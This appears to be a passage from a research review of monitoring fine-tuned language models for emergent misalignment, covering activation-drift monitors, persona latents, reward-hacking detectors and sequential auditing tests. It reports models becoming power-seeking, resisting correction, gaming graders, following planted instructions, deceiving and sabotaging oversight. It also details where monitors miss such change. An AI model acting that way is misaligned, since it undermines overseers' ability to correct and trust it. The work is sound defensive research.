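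General tests on outputs can also detect changes early. Model Equality Testing often detected harmless fine-tuning after 42 steps, and the log-probability test by Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step. A fair comparison would pair MMD on activations with one of these tests, since neither shows whether a change is harmful, and a trait score with something like Nadaf's margin. Most studies instead compare an internal score with a few dozen or a few hundred judged answers.

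### A monitor built from seven trait scores

The most detailed timing evidence comes from Nghiem and colleagues. Their monitor uses the drift scores described earlier, giving each checkpoint one score for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

To turn these numbers into an alarm, they used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four calibration datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests. At each checkpoint they measured misalignment by asking the model 72 open-ended questions and having GPT-4o score the answers. They then trained a random forest for each model to predict the misalignment rate from the seven numbers. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if its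 measured rate is above 6%, and the alarm goes off if the predicted rate is.

The test used three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations. Three random seeds per model and dataset gave 36 training runs and 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged five safe ones (2.0%). Because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, Nghiem and colleagues resampled whole runs to calculate the 95% intervals, which were 0.4% to 3.6% for misses and 0.4% to 4.4% for false positives.

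| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait scores | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Only the main axis along which those scores drift | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Seven principal components of the activation shift | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Length of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The direction of the shift adds information, because its length alone missed about a quarter of the dangerous checkpoints. The choice of directions also matters, as the earlier comparison with unrelated and random directions showed. Three of the seven traits (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility) were enough to match the full monitor's error rates, and honesty alone missed only 2.8%.

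### The same prompts with safe and dangerous answers

Harmful and harmless datasets usually differ in topic and style, so a monitor could be responding to those differences rather than to harmfulness. Nghiem and colleagues therefore took a dataset of answers that encourage recklessness in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They trained each model separately on the two versions.

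Models trained on the dangerous answers reached 7.4% to 26.4% misalignment, while those trained on the safe answers reached at most 0.5%. In Llama and Qwen, safe training still moved the seven activation scores 72% and 65% as far as dangerous training did, but the monitor predicted only 21% and 39% as much misalignment. Across all checkpoints, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints, and missed four of them.

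This is good evidence that harmful training leaves a distinctive trace, but the monitor needs examples to learn what that trace looks like. When Nghiem and colleagues left bad medical advice out of the calibration data and tested the monitor on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. In another test, they removed every harmful-advice dataset from the calibration data but added extreme sports, and the monitor missed only 7.6% of dangerous advice checkpoints. Without extreme sports, it missed 68%, but for three of the four models it had at most three dangerous checkpoints to learn from. The monitor can evidently generalise between topics, but a developer first has to train some misaligned models on purpose to calibrate it.

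### A median lead time of zero

Of the 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous. The alarm went off before behaviour crossed the threshold in four of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The median lead was zero and the mean was 0.4 training steps. The early alarms came 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the late ones 10 steps behind. Llama did best on financial advice, with an average lead of 10 steps. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the monitor is mainly useful as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints to examine. Kaplan, who used their code in a separate study, also describes internal drift and measurable misalignment appearing at about the same point in training.

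The result is weaker evidence against early internal change than it may seem, because the random forest learned to predict the current misalignment rate and the alarm uses the same 6% threshold as the behavioural measure. A perfect predictor would therefore have a lead time of zero in every run. A lower alarm threshold would give earlier alarms and more false positives. All five observed false positives occurred in runs that later became dangerous, and none in the 12 runs that stayed safe. They count as errors when each checkpoint is scored separately, but they might have been useful to a developer watching the run.

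The timing is also imprecise. Checkpoints were 10 training steps apart, so shorter leads cannot be detected. If all 72 answers can be scored, a checkpoint counts as dangerous when at least five are misaligned. A model with a true misalignment rate of 4% would reach five about 16% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% would fall short about 14% of the time. Some of the early and late alarms may reflect this sampling noise.

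A better experiment would set the internal monitor and the behavioural test to the same false positive rate on harmless training runs, then record which detects a change first. It would also need more frequent checkpoints and many more answers at each one. Nghiem and colleagues' results show that their monitor takes little compute and is accurate under familiar conditions. It uses more prompts than the behavioural test (115 instead of 72), but the model doesn't have to write answers and no judge has to score them.

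### Where the calibrated monitor fails

The accuracy depends heavily on conditions staying close to those used for calibration.

| Change in conditions | Dangerous checkpoints missed at first | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters | 100% | 16.4% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 8.9% |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0%, but with every safe checkpoint flagged |

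To adjust the method for the two larger models, Nghiem and colleagues trained a new random forest on each model's own calibration runs. For full fine-tuning, they chose a new alarm threshold using the test labels, so the 8.9% is better than a developer could expect in practice.

Under full fine-tuning, drift along the main axis levelled off within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA. Behaviour also changed quickly, with 382 of the 468 checkpoints dangerous. Measurements every 10 steps are too far apart to show whether the internal drift or the behaviour changed first.

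The monitor probably fails on models that start out misaligned because each score measures the change since the start of fine-tuning. If most of the shift has already happened, there is little left to measure. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model would have this problem if the model had already drifted before they received it.

Long training runs can cause false alarms. During 626 steps of training on ordinary instruction data, an alarm based only on the main drift axis flagged about 69% of the harmless checkpoints. Accounting for the number of training steps reduced this to at most 2.8% for any of the four models, and the alarm still caught every dangerous checkpoint in a matching run on risky financial advice.

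### A "toxic persona" at 5% harmful data

The best-known evidence for early warning concerns the share of harmful data. It comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of GPT-4o that used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, called latents. The researchers ranked the latents by how much their activity increased after fine-tuning on bad data, then tested which ones affected misalignment. A "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. Adding its direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting that direction from misaligned models' activations reduced misalignment.

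They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data. When only 5% of the examples were insecure code or subtly incorrect health advice, the toxic persona latent rose substantially, but measured misalignment was 0%. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and at 75% for code.

The gap is large, but it is in the share of bad data, not in time. The models trained on 5% bad data were not measurably misaligned when training ended, so an alarm about them would be a false positive under Nghiem and colleagues' definition. The alarm could still be a useful sign that the training data needs checking, which is one of the uses Wang and colleagues suggest.

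A measured rate of 0% also does not rule out rare misbehaviour. In another experiment in the paper, a single answer accounts for a misalignment score of 0.1%, which suggests around 1,000 answers per model. Finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. The evaluation also counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers, so it could miss other problems. Wang and colleagues describe a model trained to cheat on coding problems that scored 0% on this evaluation, although other tests showed it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona latent had also risen, so the internal measure detected a change that this evaluation missed.

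Wang and colleagues also had the advantage of knowing what to look for. They chose the latent using models that were already misaligned, and they describe their case as relatively simple, with brief fine-tuning and easily detected misbehaviour. When they instead ranked latents by activity on the fine-tuning data, without using the misalignment questions, the toxic persona latent was still among the top 100, but someone would then have to recognise it as the important one.

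There is good evidence that directions like this help cause the misbehaviour. Nadaf removed a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Their causal role makes such directions worth monitoring, but it doesn't mean they move before the answers change.

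The gap between 5% and 25% may not appear in other models either. In Kaplan's experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the internal readings and the answers changed together as the share of harmful medical advice grew. In a model that reasons before answering, the answers lagged far behind the internal readings.

### CANARY's alarm at 1%

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reports detecting internal change at an even lower share of harmful training data. The method runs 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and takes the difference between their activations at a middle layer. It then passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder, removes features associated with writing style, and uses the squared length of what remains as the drift score. When 1% of the training data was harmful medical advice, the score separated contaminated models from clean ones with an AUC of 1.000. Misbehaviour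 did not appear in the generated text until the share reached 7.5%.

The 7.5% figure comes from a weak behavioural test, which used 30 prompts and flagged a model if at least two answers (more than 5%) were harmful. If a model's true rate of harmful answers were 3%, the test would miss that model about 77% of the time.

Parekh also describes the contamination as invisible to every defence that works on outputs, but the comparison covers only generated text. On a separate task, picking out individual harmful prompts, Parekh compared CANARY with a measure of how far the two models' next-token probabilities differ, and both had an AUC of 0.96. This simpler measure would quite possibly also have detected the contaminated models at 1%.

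The standardised difference between contaminated and clean models hardly changed with the share of harmful data. It was 3.28 at 1%, 2.99 at 10% and 3.67 at 20%. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share assumes that the score rises in proportion to the share, which would make the difference at 20% about 20 times that at 1%. The score may therefore depend on something other than the amount of harmful data. It doesn't rise after just any training, since harmless fine-tuning and random tokens gave an AUC of about 0.5.

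CANARY's tests at 1% contamination used only one model, with half a billion parameters, although the abstract reports the result for four architectures. At 5%, three of the four architectures had an AUC of at least 0.95. Kaplan notes that neither CANARY nor Nghiem and colleagues' monitor includes a null test on an unchanged model. CANARY is an interesting proposal but weak evidence that activations reveal contamination before outputs do.

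### Is there a sudden transition to detect?

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests that there is often time to act on an early warning. It tracked models from four families through 40 steps of fine-tuning on insecure code, saving a checkpoint every five steps. On average, 93% of the learning on the coding task came before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

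However, this study found the safe stopping points with behavioural evaluations alone. An internal monitor would be worth adding only if it gave earlier warnings than regular evaluations of this kind or took fewer resources to run.

Some researchers have looked for a sharp internal change that marks the onset of misalignment. Turner and colleagues reported one in the LoRA weights, where the direction of training seemed to turn abruptly as the model became misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this in Qwen2.5-14B, which they trained alternately on bad and good financial advice. If $v_t$ is a vector of LoRA weights at step $t$, their measure is

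$$\cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\big),$$

which is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and 1 if they turn back the way they came.

The measure spiked around step 200, but Rao and colleagues found no matching change in misalignment. In later phases it rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Gradient size did not reliably predict the onset of misalignment either. The spike occurred with a very small LoRA adapter, but Rao and colleagues appear to compare it with misalignment rates from a larger one, which makes the mismatch less certain.

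These results undermine one proposed warning sign, in one model. They don't contradict Nghiem and colleagues, because Rao and colleagues measured weights and gradients, not activations along trait directions. A turn in the weights shows that training has changed direction, which can happen for many reasons.

In Rao and colleagues' behavioural tests, the misaligned model at first seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice, and further bad advice no longer affected it. But the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. In any timing study, an apparent lead or lag between activations and behaviour could just as easily come from a superficial feature of the training data, such as answer length.

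### Behaviour can change first

In some experiments visible behaviour changes first, whereas an early warning needs the internal change to come first. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial language with known grammar rules. They then deleted half the rules and fine-tuned the models on text that used only the rest. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules but could still interpret them in prompts. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

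To track the internal change, Luo and colleagues took pairs of inputs that meant the same thing, one written with a deleted rule and the other with a surviving rule. At each checkpoint, they measured how similar the activations for the two inputs were. The similarity stayed close to its maximum long after the behaviour had changed.

They attribute the two changes to different causes. The training data consistently pushes the model away from using the deleted rules, so the relevant weights move a distance proportional to $\eta t$ after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$. The representations change only through accumulated random noise in the updates, which moves the weights a distance proportional to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. If this is right, tripling the learning rate should make the behaviour change three times as fast and the representations nine times as fast. The experiments matched both predictions.

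Luo and colleagues found the same order in a small model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, and its representations of French began to deteriorate only after that. Until then, a little more training could restore its French almost immediately. They found a similar separation in two Qwen coding models, but only in some cases.

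This contradicts any general rule that internal change comes first, but it has limited bearing on misalignment. The models were losing an ability, whereas a model that becomes misaligned acquires or strengthens a tendency. Unlike a drift test, the internal measure also compares two inputs within one checkpoint, so it would not change if fine-tuning shifted both activations by the same amount. An MMD test comparing old activations with new ones might have detected such a shift immediately.

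The measure is closer to a probe that tests whether the model still represents a distinction. A developer who tracked only such a probe could see its readings stay steady long after the model's behaviour had changed.

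## When internal readings and behaviour disagree

An internal reading, such as a trait score, can disagree with behaviour in two ways. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, behaviour changed while the internal measure stayed almost the same. The opposite can also happen, with a reading that moves while the answers seem unchanged. There are three quite different explanations for this:

- The internal change is harmless.
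- The change could affect behaviour, but something suppresses it in the setting tested.
- Behaviour has changed, but the test is too weak to detect it.

### Harmless changes and weak tests

Almost any fine-tuning moves activations, so harmless changes are common. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming problems. During supervised fine-tuning, the activations' total distance from their starting point was a poor guide to behaviour, because it kept growing even when behaviour that had worsened early on, such as sycophancy, partly recovered.

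A narrower reading tracked behaviour better. For each of seven traits, Elcock and colleagues measured the distance between the average activations for examples with and without the trait. Changes in this distance correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute coefficients between 0.57 and 0.95. Some of the correlation may arise because supervised fine-tuning changed both activations and behaviour more than reinforcement learning did.

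The same amount of movement along a trait-related axis can also have very different consequences. Nghiem and colleagues describe two Llama runs that moved equally far along their main drift axis, but 4.0% of answers were misaligned in one and 29.2% in the other.

A behavioural test can be weak because it has too few questions or averages over too many kinds of behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that a low overall misalignment rate can hide large shifts in individual behaviours. Kaplan found an example in a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour. After fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, the overall score fell by only 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise, but the score for self-interest fell by about 18. Picking the largest of several noisy changes tends to exaggerate its size, so Kaplan wrote new self-interest questions for the main study, and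 the score on those fell by 12 points.

### A behavioural test with a known resolution

Kaplan's main test has three parts. Thirty questions on self-interest test whether the model would decline resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need. Another thirty test whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these sixty questions has six paraphrases. The third part is 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. A separate language model labels each answer, and the score is the percentage of aligned answers. Answers to paraphrases of one question tend to be similar, so the confidence intervals come from resampling whole questions.

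Every model answered the test twice, so comparing its two sets of answers provides a null test. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference between the two sets excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that the test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% level. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. For 80% of estimates to reach that point, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

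On self-interest, the smallest change the test could detect was about 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering, 6.5 to 8 points when it didn't, and 8 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. On harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points, so that part of the test could miss large changes.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

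Kaplan fine-tuned both models on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions and for the same amount of training, but varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The comparison model was fine-tuned only on correct answers, so the table excludes the effect of fine-tuning on medical advice in general.

| Harmful share of training answers | Change in self-interest score, reasoning on | Change in self-interest score, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading |
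|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% | 100% |

Score changes are for Qwen, in percentage points, and negative numbers mean fewer aligned answers. The internal reading uses Nghiem and colleagues' power-seeking direction and is expressed as a percentage of the shift in the model trained only on harmful answers.

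With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers seemed no different in self-interest from the comparison model. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so any change was probably less than 3 points. That limit is slightly too low, because the two models ran on different servers, and the unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower.

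At 25% harmful answers, the evidence of change in self-interest is weak in both the internal readings and the behaviour. The interval for the behavioural change with reasoning off includes zero. The internal reading of 20% is only slightly larger than the 16% difference between two models trained on identical data with different random seeds. Resampling the prompts changed the internal readings by only 1–3%, so error bars based on prompts alone would have made the shift look much more certain than it was.

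When 75% of the training answers were harmful, Llama's internal power-seeking reading had reached 94% of its full shift, while its behavioural self-interest score had fallen by 18.6 points, 61% of its eventual drop. Kaplan trained no Llama models on shares between 0% and 75%, so the results don't show which changed first.

### How much reasoning it takes

In a further experiment, Kaplan limited how long Qwen could reason. After training on 75% harmful answers, the self-interest score was 21 points below the comparison model's with no reasoning, but only 5 points below with up to 256 tokens of reasoning. In most of those runs, the model hadn't finished reasoning when it had to answer. After training on harmful answers alone, the drop was 40 points with no reasoning, 20 with up to 256 tokens, and still about 16 with longer reasoning.

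Some of the effect may come from having any text before the answer. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots, or a repeated sentence, reduced the drop at 75% from 23 points to 15. This is less certain, because filler differed significantly from no reasoning in only one of four comparisons.

The model does not seem to reach a harmful conclusion and then conceal it. At 75%, only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning may have mainly changed direct answers, because the training examples contained no reasoning. Reasoning may also bring back behaviour from the model's original safety training. Reasoning also raises the comparison model's score, from 84% to 97%. This leaves less room for differences to show, but the effect is too small to hide a 30-point drop.

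### Which configuration the reading describes

Kaplan took the internal readings on the prompt, before any answer, with reasoning off. The fair comparison is therefore with answers given with reasoning off, and the two broadly agree. The striking disagreement appears only when readings from one configuration are compared with answers from another.

The experiment doesn't show that the model was in a "drifted" state when it reasoned and then answered well. Testing that would require reading the activations after the reasoning, just before the final answer. If they had moved back towards the comparison model's activations, internal readings and behaviour would agree in both configurations.

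An evaluator with no access to activations could have found the change by switching reasoning off, which also weakens the case that internal monitoring is the only way to detect such a change.

The wording of the prompt can suppress misbehaviour too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. With up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they used the system prompt to request answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the training data, the rate rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%. In another experiment, a model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour could pass the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with code-related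 cues.

In Wang and colleagues' study, the "toxic persona" latent rose at 5% insecure code although measured misalignment was 0%. Dubiński and colleagues found some misalignment even at 5% when the prompt included the Python cue, so the latent may have reflected an existing tendency that the standard questions didn't reveal. This is only a guess, because the two studies used separately fine-tuned models, and Dubiński and colleagues trained theirs through an interface that gives no access to activations.

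### Probes that recognise the situation but not the action

A reading can also miss behaviour it was expected to predict. The probe may be out of date, or the behaviour may depend on directions in activation space that the probe does not measure. The probe may also have learned to detect situations in which misbehaviour happens, but not whether the model will misbehave in them.

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether internal readings could predict unsafe actions before a model took them. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginning of an unsafe response and trained probes on the activations at the last token of that text. The probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next had an AUC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than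 always guessing the more common outcome. When trained on one subject area and tested on another, probes did no better than that guess in five of six cases.

In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a direction separated the fine-tuned version from the original with an AUC of 1.000 but did not help predict what the model would do. Its score did not cross the alarm threshold in any of 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action.

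The choice of training examples may explain part of this failure. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, studied agents that read emails and other documents containing planted instructions. In his main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B followed the planted instructions in 141 cases and ignored them in 99, and another 40 cases had none. A probe trained to separate the 141 cases from all the others learned mainly to detect planted instructions. It perfectly distinguished cases where the model ignored planted instructions from cases without any, but when planted instructions were present, its AUC for predicting in advance whether the model would follow them was only 0.672.

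Training the same kind of probe only on attacked cases raised the AUC to 0.763, and switching to logistic regression raised it to 0.853. When related tasks were kept together in either the training or the test set, the logistic probe's AUC was 0.795. The activations therefore contained some information about the coming action, up to two steps ahead. But a classifier given only the text did about as well, with AUCs of 0.855 and 0.780 respectively. Sinha did not rerun Fomin and colleagues' experiments, so the choice of training examples is only a possible explanation of their results.

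### Detecting reward hacking during generation

More encouraging results come from work on reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models with LoRA, on ordinary instructions, on examples of reward hacking, or on mixtures of the two. Their monitor works as follows:

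1. Record the activations in the last four layers for every token the model generates.
2. Convert them to sparse autoencoder features and compress these with PCA.
3. Use logistic regression to estimate the probability that each activation came from the model trained only on reward hacking rather than the one trained only on ordinary data.
4. Average these probabilities over tokens and layers, and raise an alarm if the result is at least 0.5.

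Although the monitor was not trained on the mixed models, its average score rose with the share of reward-hacking data, levelling off somewhat in Qwen. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers, the monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.76 and 0.95 on the mixed models. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often GPT-4o found reward hacking. If it did so in 80% of answers, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89.

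The signal often appeared while the model was still reasoning. In Llama, it was strongest early and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. The logistic regression learned to tell two models apart, just as a drift classifier does, so a high score early in the reasoning could mean that the model had reward-hacking data in its training, not that a bad answer was coming. To predict a particular answer, the monitor would have to separate hacked from honest answers by the same model.

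In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) then used the same monitor on agents in a text-based game. They added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader. The table shows the results for Qwen.

| Reward-hacking share of training data | Average monitor score | Steps on which the agent chose an easy grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.495 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.3% |
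| 10% | 0.283 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 22.5% |
| 100% | 0.966 | 1.0% |

Both kinds of disagreement appear here. The model trained only on reward hacking had the highest score but rarely cheated, while the 10% model cheated more often than the control despite a lower score. (The paper's overall exploit rates are twice as high, 45.0% for the 50% model, apparently because they count each of these actions twice.)

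Wilhelm and Kao also tried to predict the agent's next action. Flagging the 20% of steps that the monitor's score alone ranked as riskiest caught 68% of the exploits. However, the 50% model accounts for about three quarters of the exploits but only 8% of the steps, so much of this success could come from recognising that model. For a broader category of bad actions, the monitor's score alone had an AUC of just 0.565. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next token and information about the situation raised the AUC to 0.667.

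### Evidence that an internal change matters

A dose response is useful evidence. If harmful training data causes a change, a larger share of it should usually produce a larger change, and behaviour should change with it in at least one configuration. Kaplan's power-seeking reading meets this standard, but Parekh's CANARY score was about as high at 1% harmful data as at 20%. A dose response isn't enough on its own, because increasing the share of harmful answers also makes their style more common.

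Matched benign training, which Nghiem and colleagues also used, helps rule out such explanations. In Kaplan's results, training on correct medical advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading without making the model more self-interested. The additional shift from harmful answers was about half as large. Without the matched control, most of the total shift would have looked like a move towards power-seeking.

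With reasoning off, even the correct-advice model refused 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the unmodified model. A matched control isolates the effect of the harmful answers, but a developer who plans to release the fine-tuned model also needs to compare it with the unmodified model.

Intervening on the activations tests whether a direction can affect behaviour at all. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a probe may read information that plays no part in the model's choices. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) measures the average activation shift caused by fine-tuning and adds multiples of it to the original model's activations. This produced significantly more misalignment than adding a random vector. A multiplier of 1 is especially informative because it reproduces the average shift at its actual size. A strong effect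 at ten times that size would be much weaker evidence about the update.

As with trait scores, random vectors are a fairly weak control. When Fomin and colleagues used emotion directions to steer a model in a blackmail scenario, the effects looked less specific to emotion once they also tried learned directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

An intervention can also fail because it uses the wrong direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between a classifier's weights and the plain difference in means. They adjusted the strength of each intervention so that all disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection was. *Capacity, Responsiveness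 and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later layers, which made them much better for steering and lowered their median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. If steering along a drift classifier's weights does nothing, it is worth trying the difference in means before concluding that the change is harmless.

Behavioural tests should cover the configurations in which people will use the model, including shorter reasoning or none, and prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. A non-significant result is not enough to call a change harmless. Elcock and colleagues used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a change larger than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, 32 of 60 comparisons after supervised fine-tuning showed no meaningful change and 18 showed a shift. The other ten were inconclusive, though a test for significant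 differences alone could easily have reported them as "no change".

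## Testing repeatedly after deployment

The tests described so far compare two versions of a model once. A team that monitors a model after release repeats the test weekly or even hourly, and each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. With 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or about 93%.

Adding data to an inconclusive test and running it again causes the same problem. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a drug trial that finds nothing with 100 participants, then tests again with 200 and rejects the null hypothesis. The second result isn't valid at the stated significance level, because the researchers gave themselves two chances to reject it. Rerunning a z-test on recent data after every new observation is a common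 way to monitor a language model that grades answers. When Li (2026) simulated this method in *Who Drifted*, it raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing changed.

With a Bonferroni correction for 52 tests, each p-value would need to be below about 0.001 to trigger an alarm, and a weekly test would need about 2.2 times as many prompts for the same power. The team also has to fix the number of tests in advance, and the correction doesn't combine weak evidence from several weeks.

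If the prompts are fixed and the computation is deterministic, an unchanged model produces identical activations every week, so repeating the test adds no false alarms. False alarms come from new prompts, randomly sampled answers, numerical noise and harmless updates, each of which is another chance to exceed the threshold.

### Betting against "no change"

Tests by betting let a team check the evidence as often as it likes. Suppose in each round, the team sends a new prompt to both the original model and the current one, and a bettor guesses which answer came from the current model. The bettor starts with 1 unit of wealth and stakes half of it each time, so a correct guess multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. If the two versions behave identically, every guess has a 50% chance of being right and wealth stays the same on average.

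The test raises an alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% level. If the versions are identical, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. If the chance were higher, a bettor could plan to stop at 20 and finish with more, on average, than the 1 unit they started with, which is impossible in a fair game. This result is Ville's inequality, and it means the team can stop at any time without raising the false positive rate above 5%.

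When the versions differ, good predictions make wealth grow. A bettor who guesses right 80% of the time typically reaches a wealth of 20 in about 16 rounds. With the same stake, a bettor who is right 60% of the time slowly loses money, but would typically reach 20 in about 150 rounds by staking one fifth of current wealth each round. The stake size affects the test's power but not its validity.

The general formula for wealth after round $t$ is

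$$W_t = W_{t-1}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[f_t(x_t) - f_t(y_t)]\big),$$

where $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the reference and new observations, $\lambda_t$ is the stake, and $f_t$ is a function that should score reference observations higher. It can be a classifier's score or MMD's witness function. The bettor has to choose $f_t$ and $\lambda_t$ using earlier rounds only. Each observation thus serves first as test data and then as training data, so there is no need to set any aside.

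Xu and colleagues improve the choice of stake. Earlier methods set the stake from the performance of past bets, but those bets used functions learned from less data. Their method instead estimates how well the current function would do on each past observation if trained on all the others. This gave more power on several kernel tests.

Being able to stop at any time reduces a test's power. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) compares two tests of whether a normal mean is 0 or 0.3, with up to 100 observations. An ordinary z-test run after all 100 observations detects the difference 91% of the time, while the usual sequential test detects it 79% of the time, even when given the true effect size in advance.

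### An auditing test with a tolerance

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* applies betting to behaviour. Each prompt goes to the original and the current model, and a scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. A small neural network $\phi$, trained on earlier batches, then bets on the two scores $b$ and $b'$. Each prompt multiplies the wealth by

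$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

The distance between the versions is the largest average difference $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any allowed network can achieve. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the numerator averages at most $1 + \epsilon$, which is never more than $e^\epsilon$. Wealth then doesn't grow on average, so the 5% guarantee covers every change within the tolerance.

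With $\epsilon = 0$, the researchers tested versions of three models after fine-tuning had removed their safety training. Using up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the Llama 3 8B versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each model with itself, the false positive rate stayed below 5%.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks and varied the tolerance. At $\epsilon = 0.0038$, the estimated distance caused by changing the model's sampling settings, the test flagged all five versions in every run. Detection rates fell as the tolerance approached each version's own estimated distance from the original.

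In a translation experiment, the tolerance was 0.0072, the distance that adding worked examples to the prompt caused. The test compared Llama 3, whose average translation score was 0.168, with Aya-23-8B, whose average was 0.297. It detected the difference after 100 samples in nearly all of 32 runs.

The test needs a reliable score for the behaviour in question, which is hard to build for deception. It also isn't designed to find changes that affect very few prompts, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret phrase.

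### How much change to tolerate in activations

With enough data, a test for exact equality will find almost any update "significant". Adding a tolerance avoids this because the new null hypothesis, that the change is within the tolerance, can be true. More data then makes the test less likely to flag a change within the tolerance.

Drift just above the tolerance is still hard to detect. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) explains that at any fixed sample size, no test can reliably separate a tolerated distance from one that should raise an alarm if the gap between them is too small.

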